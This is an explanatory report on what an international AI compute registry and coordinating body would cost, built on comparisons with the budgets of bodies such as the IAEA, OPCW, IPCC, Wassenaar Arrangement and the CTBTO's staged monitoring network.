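# Funding international regulatory bodies in stages, and what a compute registry and coordinating body for AI would cost

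## What a compute registry and a coordinating body would do, and how international bodies are paid for

A compute registry records who owns the chips that train and run advanced AI systems and, in some designs, where the chips are and who rents them. A coordinating body is a permanent secretariat that maintains common rules, shares information among states and convenes them to make decisions. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several versions of both so that governments can know who is able to build the most powerful AI systems. No international registry of this kind exists yet, and the proposals describe its duties in some detail but include almost nothing about its cost. Any estimate therefore has to draw on what comparable bodies spend and on a count of the staff and equipment that each duty would need.

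### Why governments would track chips

Training a large AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, which is processing power. Data and algorithms are very hard to keep track of. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a set of 250 billion web pages, and researchers publish many important algorithms in journals. Compute is easier to track because AI chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and few factories can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the number of plants making advanced chips at fewer than two dozen in 2023. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the next step, the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) includes an estimate that these chips make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

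This advantage may not last. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts revise the threshold regularly. Chips are also spreading. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that sales to many small owners will make it much harder to bring the hardware under control later, and urges states to find existing stockpiles now. A registry that began with only new chips would miss those stockpiles.

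### What governments track already

The paperwork for US export controls is the closest thing to a compute registry today. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) explains that since January 2026 BIS has considered case by case whether to license some sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

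According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside the export rules. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not import. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. It requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of chip speed. That is the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting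 GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, that a later change of use can require a licence, and that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain one.

One part of the rule comes close to a register. It added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list of destinations for which exports need a licence, except when the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in the United States. Exporters who use the exception must file monthly reports. Each report gives the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The reports give one government a list of shipments by model and quantity, but they don't track individual chips from owner to owner.

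Governments may soon require more reporting. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual US defence bill, though the bill had not yet passed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some way of detecting whether exported chips have been diverted, such as location checks or periodic audits. Malaysia also plans a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the US-controlled chips they import. But an analyst in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says that operators who provide only the building and the power may not know who finally uses the chips.

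### A registry's work, step by step

The fullest account of a registry's daily work is Adam Jones's 2024 proposal for an international non-profit called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. The proposal appears in LessWrong's *Compute Governance* index.

Manufacturers would give each chip a unique identifier and send it to the registry automatically. Most already issue serial numbers, but Jones wants identifiers that are hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. A small security component holding a secret key could do this. Such components cost under a dollar as separate parts, compared with more than $40,000 for an AI chip, although a secure version would have to be built into the AI chip's own silicon. Jones would register any chip that could feasibly be a significant part of training a high-risk model. There is a case for including doubtful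 chips, since deleting an entry later is easier than tracing an unregistered chip.

When a chip is sold, the buyer would have to confirm the sale. Otherwise a seller could report a false sale and secretly keep the chip. The registry would check each company's identity once, when it opens an account, and ask who ultimately owns it, to prevent purchases through shell companies. Updates to the registry would be due within about seven days. Tracking would end when a chip is sold to a low-risk buyer, such as a person buying a graphics card for games, leaving only an order number on record in case the chip turns up somewhere suspicious. Large retailers would be audited to confirm that these sales were real.

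Rentals would create far more registry entries than sales. Many AI companies rent their chips from cloud providers, sometimes by the hour, so Jones proposes an automatic link that would let a provider record a rental on the customer's account. Owners would also report chips that are destroyed, lost or stolen, and a large loss would prompt an investigation.

The registry then has to decide who may see its data. The most restrictive option would let each state see only the chips on its own territory. The registry could extend access to every state in a treaty, then to vetted researchers, and finally to the public. Jones would start from full publication, but concedes that thieves might match the data against ship and aircraft trackers to find valuable cargo, and that a state seeing a rival's lead might hurry to catch up. The choice also affects cost, because a confidential registry needs guarded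 systems and screened staff that a public one could partly do without.

A registry's usefulness depends on the reports it receives. To enforce reporting, Jones considers treaty obligations, fines under national law, and cutting persistent offenders off from further chips. The most unusual idea is a refundable deposit. The manufacturer would pay, say, 5% of a chip's price into a fund, which would return the money to the chip's registered owner in five equal yearly instalments. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000 and each refund $400. An owner who failed to register would get nothing back, and an unclaimed refund would alert the registry that a chip may have gone missing. The scheme needs the cooperation of a few manufacturers rather than the many governments a treaty would require.

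The deposits would be large compared with most of what a small registry handles. If makers registered a million such chips a year (an illustrative number, not one of Jones's), the fund would hold up to $6 billion from the fifth year on. Almost none of that would be income, since it belongs to the chips' owners. But someone would have to guard, invest and pay out the money, and whoever kept the interest would have a considerable source of income.

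### How the other designs differ

In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a Global Compute Registry that would list computing clusters instead of chips. Anyone with a large cluster in a member state would report its location and capacity, any change of possession, and who uses it and for what purpose. The registry would have far fewer entries than OHGOOD's, but it would be part of a larger institution, an International Compute Governance Consortium that the G7 would help to found and any country could join. The consortium would publish an annual report, write standards for the use of compute, and assess the economic, social and environmental effects of compute. Much of the money saved on data entry would probably be spent on analysts.

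Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis looked at what the United States could do alone. Registering chips at manufacture would need the cooperation of only two or three vendors, because Nvidia and AMD held over 95% of the market. Tracking the chips afterwards would be harder, because the United States would have to stretch its export rules much further to make two foreign companies report a sale between themselves, and doing so would probably anger its allies. The group also noted that a president can order the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to set up a register, but BIS was badly short of money and extra funds normally need Congress's approval.

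Belfield proposes building international oversight in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and then form a network, while governments agree on safety standards at international summits, which he suggests should have a permanent secretariat. Later, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check compliance, beginning with published documents and remote signals and ending with trial inspections of data centres. Alongside it, a Secure Chips Agreement would start with a registry that could run on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The agreement would then add random audits, security features on the chips, and finally a refusal to export to states outside the agency's rules. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA did not have its model inspection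 agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, wants far more, and sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitoring those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access. States would also have to find chips already in circulation through supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The United States and China would lead the governing council. A separate MIRI treaty draft instead puts a council of 15 states in charge,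 above an International Superintelligence Agency with divisions for chip tracking, chip use and research controls.

### Three levels of ambition

These designs sort into three levels, according to what the staff would have to do.

| Level | Work | Closest designs |
|---|---|---|
| Register only | Open accounts, check identities, record chips or clusters, correct and protect the data | OHGOOD's basic functions; the start of Belfield's chip agreement; at national scale, Convergence Analysis |
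| Register with a coordinating secretariat | All of the above, plus common rules, meetings of states, published analysis and follow-up of doubtful reports | CFG; the middle phases of Belfield's agency |
| Both, with on-site inspection | All of the above, plus trained inspectors, travel, equipment and secure handling of what they find | The last phase of Belfield's agency; Scher and colleagues |

Declarations can be verified at every level. A register can compare a seller's report with the buyer's, and the time a chip takes to answer a signal can show roughly how far away the chip is. The body sends people to check in person only at the third level.

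That level covers a very wide range. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a data centre able to train a frontier model needs so many chips that diversion on that scale should show up in a sample. The arithmetic supports this for registered chips. If 1% of them are missing, a random sample of 300 will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, whether the register lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But a sample cannot find unregistered chips or show what a chip is computing. Inspectors with ongoing access, as MIRI proposes, might see what chips are computing, but this would require staff in every large facility. The worked budget below estimates the cost of each level.

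### How international bodies are paid for

An international body generally cannot tax anyone. It depends on its members, on donors or on the people who use its services.

Members approve a regular budget and pay for it mainly through assessed contributions, shares that each member is legally bound to pay under an agreed formula. Unlike most of the proposals, the MIRI treaty draft specifies a formula, which is based on the United Nations scale and has a floor and a ceiling. The UN scale starts from national income, reduces the shares of poorer and indebted countries, and for 2025–2027 keeps each state's share between 0.001% and 22%.

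A hypothetical body with four members needs $20 million a year. If contributions depended only on income, member A would pay 60%. The members agree on a ceiling of 40% for any one member, so A pays $8 million and the other three divide the remaining $12 million in proportion to their incomes.

| Member | National income ($ billion) | Bill by income alone ($ million) | Bill with a 40% ceiling ($ million) |
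|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 250 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| C | 140 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| D | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The body now depends less on A, but every other member pays 50% more. If A still refuses to pay, the body loses two-fifths of its budget, and the formula does not by itself require the other members to cover the shortfall.

Voluntary contributions are money that a government or private donor chooses to give. They can arrive quickly because nobody has to agree on a formula first, but they can also stop quickly. Donors often earmark them for a particular purpose, so a body can have plenty of money for a favoured project and too little to pay its accountants. The MIRI draft would reserve voluntary money for additional work such as safety research.

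An international body can charge its users fees. The World Intellectual Property Organization, for example, gets most of its income from fees for international patent and trademark applications. If the hypothetical body charged $5 for each new chip and makers registered a million chips in a year, it would collect $5 million, and its members would have to contribute only the remaining $15 million. However, fee income rises and falls with sales, and a registry has to keep its old records even when sales are low.

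Capital costs cover lasting equipment and software, while running costs recur every year. A database that costs $10 million and lasts five years works out to $2 million a year, on top of its operators' pay. If members do not set that sum aside each year, the body's budget will understate its true cost for five years, and they will have to find the money for a replacement in the sixth.

Budgets also cover different periods. The UN approves its regular budget every year, while the World Health Organization sets its own every two years. A longer period lets managers hire people and sign contracts with more confidence, but it commits governments whose own parliaments often approve spending one year at a time. Staged funding is a compromise in which members commit money for several years at a time and review each stage before starting the next. Some funds rely on replenishment, in which donors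 periodically negotiate their contributions for a fixed number of years.

A published figure may be the amount a secretariat requested, the amount members approved or the amount the body spent, and these can differ widely. Dividing spending by the number of staff gives the full cost per post, which includes travel, equipment, contracts and overheads as well as pay. If the hypothetical body spends all of its $20 million and has 80 staff, the full cost per post is $250,000, even if the average salary is much lower.

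## Annual budgets of existing international bodies, compared by function

Existing international bodies have annual budgets ranging from a few million dollars to several billion, depending mostly on what they do. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024), Justin Curl, then a law student at Harvard, used this range to estimate what a new AI body might cost. He noted that some proposals would need more than $100 billion in total.

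He collected recent annual budgets of 20 international organisations and sorted them into six functions that the AI researchers Maas and Villalobos had suggested. He then estimated a yearly cost range for an AI body performing each function. The budgets ranged from about $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, to the $3 billion a year that member states spend on the International Space Station.

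| Function | Curl's range for an AI body, per year | Existing bodies he discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | $5–50 million | IPCC |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | The network of national AI safety institutes |
| Standards enforcement | $50–500 million | IAEA |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | World Health Organization |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | The physics laboratory CERN |
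| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | The health funds Gavi and the Global Fund |

Each row gives an order-of-magnitude range, with the top figure ten times the bottom one. Curl does not count the staff, meetings or equipment that the new body would need. He calls the existing budgets imperfect proxies and describes, without numbers, where AI would differ. For example, an AI panel could not rely as much on unpaid scientists as the IPCC does, because it would have to report more often than the IPCC, whose main reports come out every five to seven years.

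A compute registry with a coordinating secretariat spans several rows. Publishing analysis of who holds how much compute resembles consensus-building, convening states is coordination, and following up doubtful reports comes close to enforcement. Curl's ranges would put the cost between $5 million and $500 million a year, depending on which function the body is classed under.

### Current budgets

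The table uses budget documents for 2025–2027 to check the cost of the functions that matter most for a registry. Amounts are in each body's own currency, since exchange rates make little difference at this scale. The two entries marked as estimates are rough calculations, explained below, not published totals.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff and main costs | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
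| Support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | About $1.2 million for pay alone (estimate) | Five officers in December 2025 | Assessed contributions |
| Wassenaar Arrangement secretariat | C$4.5–5.7 million (estimate) | Includes a head and three senior officers | Assessed contributions |
| IPCC | CHF 12.1 million approved for 2026 | Meetings 57%, secretariat posts 21% | Voluntary contributions |
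| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | €82.9 million approved for 2026 | Verification 40% | Assessed contributions, 96% |
| IAEA, regular budget | €442.1 million approved for 2026 | Staff 74% and nuclear verification 39% of the operating part | Assessed contributions, 98% |
| IAEA, all planned work | €758.9 million planned for 2026 | Adds technical cooperation and activities without funding | Assessed contributions, plus voluntary money |

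The IPCC's budget is well within Curl's range for scientific consensus. The OPCW's budget and the IAEA's regular budget are both within his range for enforcement, the OPCW's near the bottom and the IAEA's near the top. If the IAEA carried out everything it has planned, its spending would be well above that range.

His range for political coordination looks too high, at least for a small body. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on technologies with both civilian and military uses. It keeps common control lists, holds expert meetings and has what it calls a small secretariat in Vienna, but each state decides what to export. A coordinating body for compute would do similar work if it carried out no inspections.

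The Wassenaar Arrangement's total budget can be estimated from Canada's share. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada's assessed contribution to Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) records an annual payment of C$135,000. If all 42 members paid the same amount, the total would be C$5.7 million. If they paid in proportion to national income, it would be about C$4.5 million, since Canada has about 3% of the group's income. The real formula may differ from both, but these estimates would have to be too low by a factor of more than ten for the budget to reach Curl's $50 million.

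The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is smaller still. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists a chief, three political affairs officers, an associate officer and an intern. Members pay for the convention's work through yearly assessments, listed by country in *Latest Information* from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). If staff cost as much as at a similar small secretariat, discussed below, the five officers would cost about $1.2 million a year, not including conference rooms and interpreters.

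Some bodies charge part of their costs to users or to the states that benefit most. According to Curl, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets its members' contributions by the tonnage of their merchant fleets. The standards body ISO received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards that its members sold. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecoms standards, drew 20.9% of its 2024 budget from cost recovery, such as publication sales and filing fees. A compute registry could copy any of these methods, for instance by basing each state's contribution on the number of registered chips in its territory.

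### Nuclear inspection within the IAEA

Most of the IAEA's money goes to work other than the inspections that people usually have in mind when they propose an "IAEA for AI". *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) splits the 2026 operating budget of €436.1 million into six programmes. Nuclear verification, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, gets €171.4 million. Nuclear power and science gets €47.7 million, nuclear techniques for areas such as food, health and the environment get €48.5 million, and safety and security gets €42.8 million. Management and administration take €94.6 million, and running the programme of technical help for poorer countries takes €31.1 million. A further €6 million is for capital investment.

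The €171.4 million leaves out most of the overheads that inspectors rely on. Including a share of management and administration proportional to verification's size among the other programmes would raise the cost to about €219 million. The agency also lists €40.2 million of verification work and €11.1 million of related capital spending as unfunded, to be done only if donors provide extra money. Adding those and €1 million of funded capital would bring the total to about €271 million. All three figures are defensible estimates of the annual cost of nuclear inspection, and the highest is nearly 60% above the lowest.

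Unfunded work across the agency comes to €187.6 million for 2026, equal to 42% of the regular budget. Nuclear security, which helps states protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, is the extreme case, with €7.3 million in the regular budget and €43 million of activities that still need donors. The regular budget understates the cost of this work because members have mostly declined to pay for it through their assessments.

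The regular budget is also shrinking in real terms. The secretariat proposed a budget that would keep up with prices, which it expected to rise by 3.8% a year. Members instead agreed on "zero nominal growth", the same number of euros as in 2025. The G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, objected that the draft update for 2027 left out the price adjustment for a second year. If prices rise as the secretariat forecast, the 2027 budget will buy about 7% less than the 2025 budget did.

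The yearly figure also leaves out the health insurance owed to former staff. According to its accounts, the IAEA owed €409 million for this at the end of 2023 and had set nothing aside, because it pays the bills as they arrive. A new body would have very few pensioners and would look cheap by comparison for its first decade or two, but its members would be building up the same kind of debt.

### The cost of a post

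Staff costs make up most of these budgets. The IAEA expects to spend €324.1 million on salaries and benefits in 2026, or 74% of its operating budget, compared with 4% each on travel and equipment. In an ITU draft budget for 2026–2027, staff costs exceed 81.5% of the total. A cost estimate therefore depends mainly on the number of staff and the full cost of each post.

These shares mean that for every euro spent on staff, the IAEA spends about 35 cents on everything else in its operating budget, and the ITU spends about 23 cents. Adding between a quarter and a third to staff costs should give roughly the full cost per post, provided the new body does not need unusually expensive equipment.

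The ATT Secretariat (2026), which serves the Arms Trade Treaty from Geneva, has requested about $699,000 for staff in 2027, at the UN professional grades P4, P3 and P2. If there is one post at each grade, the average is $233,000 per post. Adding non-staff costs in the same proportion as the ITU or the IAEA raises this to between $286,000 and $314,000.

Estimates based on advertised salaries are lower. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Vacancy Notice No. 1/2026* (2026) offers a senior officer at least $103,165 in base pay plus $54,781 to adjust for living costs in Vienna, a total of about $158,000. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)* advertisement estimates pay at $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. Adding other costs in the same proportion as the IAEA's would bring these figures to $213,000 and $141,000. Both are too low because advertised salaries leave out much of what the employer pays, such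 as its share of pension contributions.

For professional staff in a city like Geneva or Vienna, $200,000 to $300,000 is a reasonable planning range. Assistants and clerks would cost less. Managers of bodies that follow UN pay scales have limited control over these costs, because they must fund any increase the UN makes to salaries or allowances. The ITU has asked its members to let it draw on reserves to cover such increases.

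### Why the budgets differ so much

Inspection makes the largest difference to a body's budget. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each ban a class of weapons, but only the chemical treaty has an organisation to check compliance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's approved budget for 2026 is about 70 to 80 times the estimated pay of the biological convention's support unit.

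The OPCW (2025) has approved 210 inspections of the chemical industry for 2026. Dividing the €33.2 million verification budget by that number gives about €158,000 per inspection. This overstates the cost of a visit, since the budget also covers other verification, such as checks on the destruction of chemical weapons. Dividing the OPCW's whole budget instead, to include the managers, lawyers and headquarters that inspectors need, gives €395,000. But for 2027 members approved 31 more inspections and only €963,000 more for verification, or about €31,000 per extra inspection. This last figure is rough, because pay and other costs also change from year to year. Still, it suggests that most of the expense is in maintaining an inspectorate, and that an AI body would save less than proportionately by visiting only a small sample of sites.

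Nuclear and chemical bodies spend part of their budgets on laboratories with specialised instruments for analysing samples. A compute registry would have little use for laboratories unless it examined chips for tampering. Its equivalent expense would be the secure computer systems needed to keep its register confidential.

Meetings are the IPCC's largest expense, accounting for CHF 6.9 million of its CHF 12.1 million budget for 2026. The IPCC budgets for them at standard rates of CHF 70,000 for each day of a full session and CHF 4,000 for each journey it pays for (IPCC, 2025). A four-day session with 120 paid journeys, mostly for delegates from poorer countries, therefore costs CHF 760,000. The 2026 budget covers two such sessions, as well as meetings of the scientists who write the reports.

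Working in several languages adds a further expense. The IPCC's 2026 budget includes CHF 663,000 for technical editing in five languages, about a fifth of the cost of the whole secretariat. The Wassenaar Arrangement works only in English, but an English-only policy would be harder to defend in a registry whose members include China, Russia and Arab states.

During a funding shortage, the IPCC (2026) estimated that it would spend CHF 9.8 million in 2027 under normal operation, but CHF 3.1 million if it held every meeting online, stopped editing, translating and printing its reports, and cut its outreach. In-person meetings, publishing and outreach therefore account for about two-thirds of its normal budget. A compute registry could hold most technical meetings online, but delegates negotiating over sensitive information will probably insist on meeting in person.

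Unpaid work keeps the IPCC's budget low. Governments and scientific institutions supply its authors, and Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that these authors volunteer hundreds of hours. The IPCC (2026) appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries for its next main assessment. If each gave 300 hours in a busy year, together they would do the work of about 117 full-time staff. At $250,000 per post, that work would cost $29 million, roughly twice the IPCC's approved budget. An AI panel that paid its experts at this rate would cost more than $40 million a year, close to the top of Curl's range for scientific consensus.

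Other bodies subsidise the IPCC too. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) provides the IPCC's office and pays its secretary, the UN Environment Programme pays the deputy secretary, and several governments host the technical units that support the authors. These subsidies can end. For 2026, WMO moved the CHF 300,000 cost of administrative services it used to provide free onto the IPCC's own budget. A compute registry that began inside an existing organisation would receive similar subsidies, and its founders should ask how long they will last.

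### The limits of costing by analogy

An approved budget is negotiated, so it may be well above or below what the job requires. For 2025, the IPCC had an approved budget of CHF 10.4 million, spent CHF 6.9 million and received CHF 3.8 million. An estimate of what a scientific panel costs could use any of these figures, and the largest is nearly three times the smallest. Part of the gap between budget and spending comes from cautious planning. The budget allowed for 120 paid journeys to the October session in Lima, but the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026) records only 78 participants with financial support, including staff and translators.

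The OPCW's members approved too small a budget for years. In a report on its 2024 results, the OPCW (2025) says that it had lost purchasing power for more than a decade before members agreed to a large increase for 2024–2025, and it describes the earlier policy of zero nominal growth as unsustainable. An analyst who used its 2022 budget as a benchmark, for example, would underestimate what its work required.

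OPCW members had previously approved 241 industry inspections a year. When the draft for 2026 lowered this to 210, the Indian delegation objected in the OPCW's *Administrative and Financial Matters*, arguing that 241 would still fit within zero nominal growth. Neither number comes from a calculation of how many inspections it would take to detect cheating with a given probability. An AI body could make that calculation for a random sample of registered chips, as in the 300-chip example above, and base its budget on the result.

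Requests can exceed the true cost, though, because members usually cut them, which gives secretariats reason to ask for more than they need. The IAEA's €187.6 million of unfunded activities may include work that its members would not miss.

The estimated cost depends even more on the choice of comparison. A compute registry with a coordinating secretariat would cost about C$5 million a year if it resembled Wassenaar, €83 million if it resembled the OPCW and €442 million if it resembled the whole IAEA. The last figure is more than a hundred times the first, so advocates can make the same proposal look trivial or extravagant by choosing a different body. Budgets can differ widely even between bodies with nearly the same name. Curl notes that the British AI safety institute had a budget of £100 million when the American one had $10 million.

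Comparisons with existing bodies are more useful when limited to particular tasks. Wassenaar is a fair guide to the cost of maintaining technical lists and holding expert meetings among a few dozen states. The IPCC's figures show what it costs to bring delegates together, and the OPCW's give a rough idea of an inspectorate's overheads. None of these bodies runs a register of millions of items that change hands, so registries that track ships, carbon credits and internet addresses are better comparisons for that task.

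### Whether money is the real obstacle

Curl argues that even a generous budget would not bring about coordination or enforcement. In his view, governments consider AI too important to leave to an international body, and the countries that dominate the chip supply chain have little reason to share control with an IAEA for AI when they and a few allies can set export controls themselves. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips fits this argument well, because one government wrote it and decides on the licences, with no international budget involved.

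The Biological Weapons Convention provides strong evidence for his view. Its 2025 meeting of members, with 119 delegations and 44 working papers, was scheduled for three days in Geneva but closed on the first, after members failed to agree on a programme of work or even on rules of procedure. A working group on strengthening the treaty had also just finished a session without completing its final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting*, 2025). More money would not have prevented either failure. In 2026 negotiators agreed on a paragraph to enlarge the support unit, but CBW Events (2026) reports that they left the number of new staff blank until they know what work the unit will have under the rest of the document.

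The IPCC has had similar trouble. By October 2025 its members had still not approved the reports of two earlier sessions, because they disagreed about whether the record could say that "many" or "most" countries had supported something. In March 2026 they again failed to agree on a timetable for the next assessment. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* (2026) points out that such disputes can cost money because they lengthen sessions.

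But Curl's argument is weaker once states have accepted a body's authority. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have already agreed to let inspectors into their factories, and the OPCW's budget determines how many factories they visit. The IAEA has legal agreements for its inspections, yet it lists €33.5 million of work on carrying them out in 2026 as unfunded. In both cases more money would buy more verification without a new treaty. Members can also use a tight budget to restrain a body they do not want to oppose openly, so a shortage of money sometimes reflects weak political support.

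The obstacles Curl describes are also more serious for some parts of a compute registry than for others. On-site inspection would need the consent of the states with the largest data centres, which money cannot secure. Registration at the factory depends on far fewer parties, and a few million dollars a year might be enough to start a working register there while the larger negotiations continue.

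## How the nuclear test monitoring network was funded in stages

Governments have paid for a large verification system under a treaty that has never taken effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. That November, its signatories set up a preparatory commission to build the system for detecting violations. The commission is still preparatory thirty years later, but most people call it the CTBTO, after the organisation it will become if the treaty enters into force. Its members budgeted about $3.15 billion for the commission between 1997 and 2025.

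The treaty cannot take effect until it is ratified by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s. According to CTBTO (2026), 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, but the treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023 (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026).

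### Stations, a data centre and inspections

The treaty provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The 170 seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground. Another 11 stations pick up sound in the oceans, and 60 detect infrasound, which is sound in the air too low for people to hear. The remaining 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of those should also be able to detect radioactive gases, which can leak from an underground explosion. The laboratories support these 80 stations.

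The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna. Computers there search the readings for possible explosions, analysts check the results, and every signatory receives both the raw data and the analysis. Each state draws its own conclusions, and the centre does not accuse anyone. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission, told Chernenko in a November 2026 interview (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*) that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT anywhere in the world. The original aim was to detect explosions of 1,000 tons, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15,000.

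If the data are inconclusive, an international team can search the site for physical evidence, but states can request such an inspection only once the treaty is in force.

### The plan of 1997

The commission's technical committee, Working Group B, drew up the first cost estimates in April 1997. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) put the remaining investment in the whole verification system at $130–140 million. Once complete, the system would cost $50 million a year to run, plus $30–40 million a year for verification staff.

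The committee divided the data centre's construction into seven phases. It planned to review the design, schedule and budget as the work progressed, and to buy computers in four orders so that each phase had only the equipment it needed.

| Phase | Work at the data centre | Planned length | Planned staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design, and rebuilding of the offices | 4–6 months | 8 |
| 2 | First computers and communications links | 4–6 months | 20 |
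| 3 | First automatic processing of data | 3–6 months | 47 |
| 4 | First tests, with analysts working two or three days a week | 4–6 months | 71 |
| 5 | Full-scale tests, seven days a week | 4–6 months | 85 |
| 6 | Formal acceptance test | 2–4 months | 85 |
| 7 | Ready for the treaty | Open | 123 |

The first six phases add up to between 21 and 34 months. Since work began in April 1997, the centre should have passed its acceptance test by early 2000 at the latest. After that, the committee planned to keep staff numbers at 85 until about three months before the treaty took effect, when the centre would recruit the rest.

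This schedule was plausible because governments had already been running a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, as part of an international technical trial. The prototype's staff would supply the specialised software free in four releases. The new centre could receive its data through Arlington until its own links were ready, and the prototype would close only in the seventh phase. The committee estimated the new centre's capital cost at $9 million, with another $2 million a year to keep its equipment up to date and $3–4 million a year to operate it, not counting pay.

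The committee wanted to spend $6 million on station equipment in 1997, choosing from a list of 18 seismic stations and one ocean station. It gave preference to sites that already had instruments or that filled gaps in coverage, and put off new stations in remote areas because even surveying them would be difficult and expensive. The listed costs ranged from $50,000 for minor work to $1.4 million for a new array (a group of linked instruments) at Luxor in Egypt. The committee also planned to expand some stations in stages. The one at Hailar in China would receive $100,000 of equipment in 1997 and become an array later, for about $2 million more.

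### What the system cost

CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts the total budgeted from 1997 to 2025 at $3,145.76 million, in the prices of each year. About 80% was for verification, including $557.57 million for a capital fund for installing and upgrading stations. Members pay partly in euros, which the secretariat converted at the rate for July 2025. At one dollar to the euro, the rate the commission uses in its annual budgets, the total would be $2.95 billion.

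The next table compares the 1997 estimates with what happened. The figure for running costs is rough because it assumes that verification took 80% of the 2025 budget, as it has over the commission's lifetime.

| Item | 1997 estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | $130–140 million for the whole verification system | $557.57 million for stations alone, 1997–2025 |
| Yearly cost of running verification, including staff | $80–90 million | About $111 million in 2025 (estimate) |
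| Data centre staff | About 125 | 103 at the end of 2025 |
| Data centre ready for the treaty | By early 2000 | Still in provisional operation in 2025 |

The capital estimate was too low by a factor of about four. US consumer prices roughly doubled over the period, so inflation alone would have raised it to no more than about $280 million. Part of the remaining increase is for upgrades and replacements that the first estimate did not cover. The committee had also based its figures on an informal inventory of existing stations, before anyone had surveyed most of the sites.

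The running costs were closer to the forecast. Allowing for inflation, $80–90 million in 1997 would be $160–180 million in 2025, well above the estimated $111 million. The data centre also has slightly fewer staff than planned. The planners had already run a prototype, and could apparently predict the analysts' work more accurately than the cost of building on a remote island.

The capital fund is less than 18% of everything the members have budgeted, so even underestimating capital costs fourfold added only about 13% of the total. Most of the money has paid the annual cost of running the system and its secretariat.

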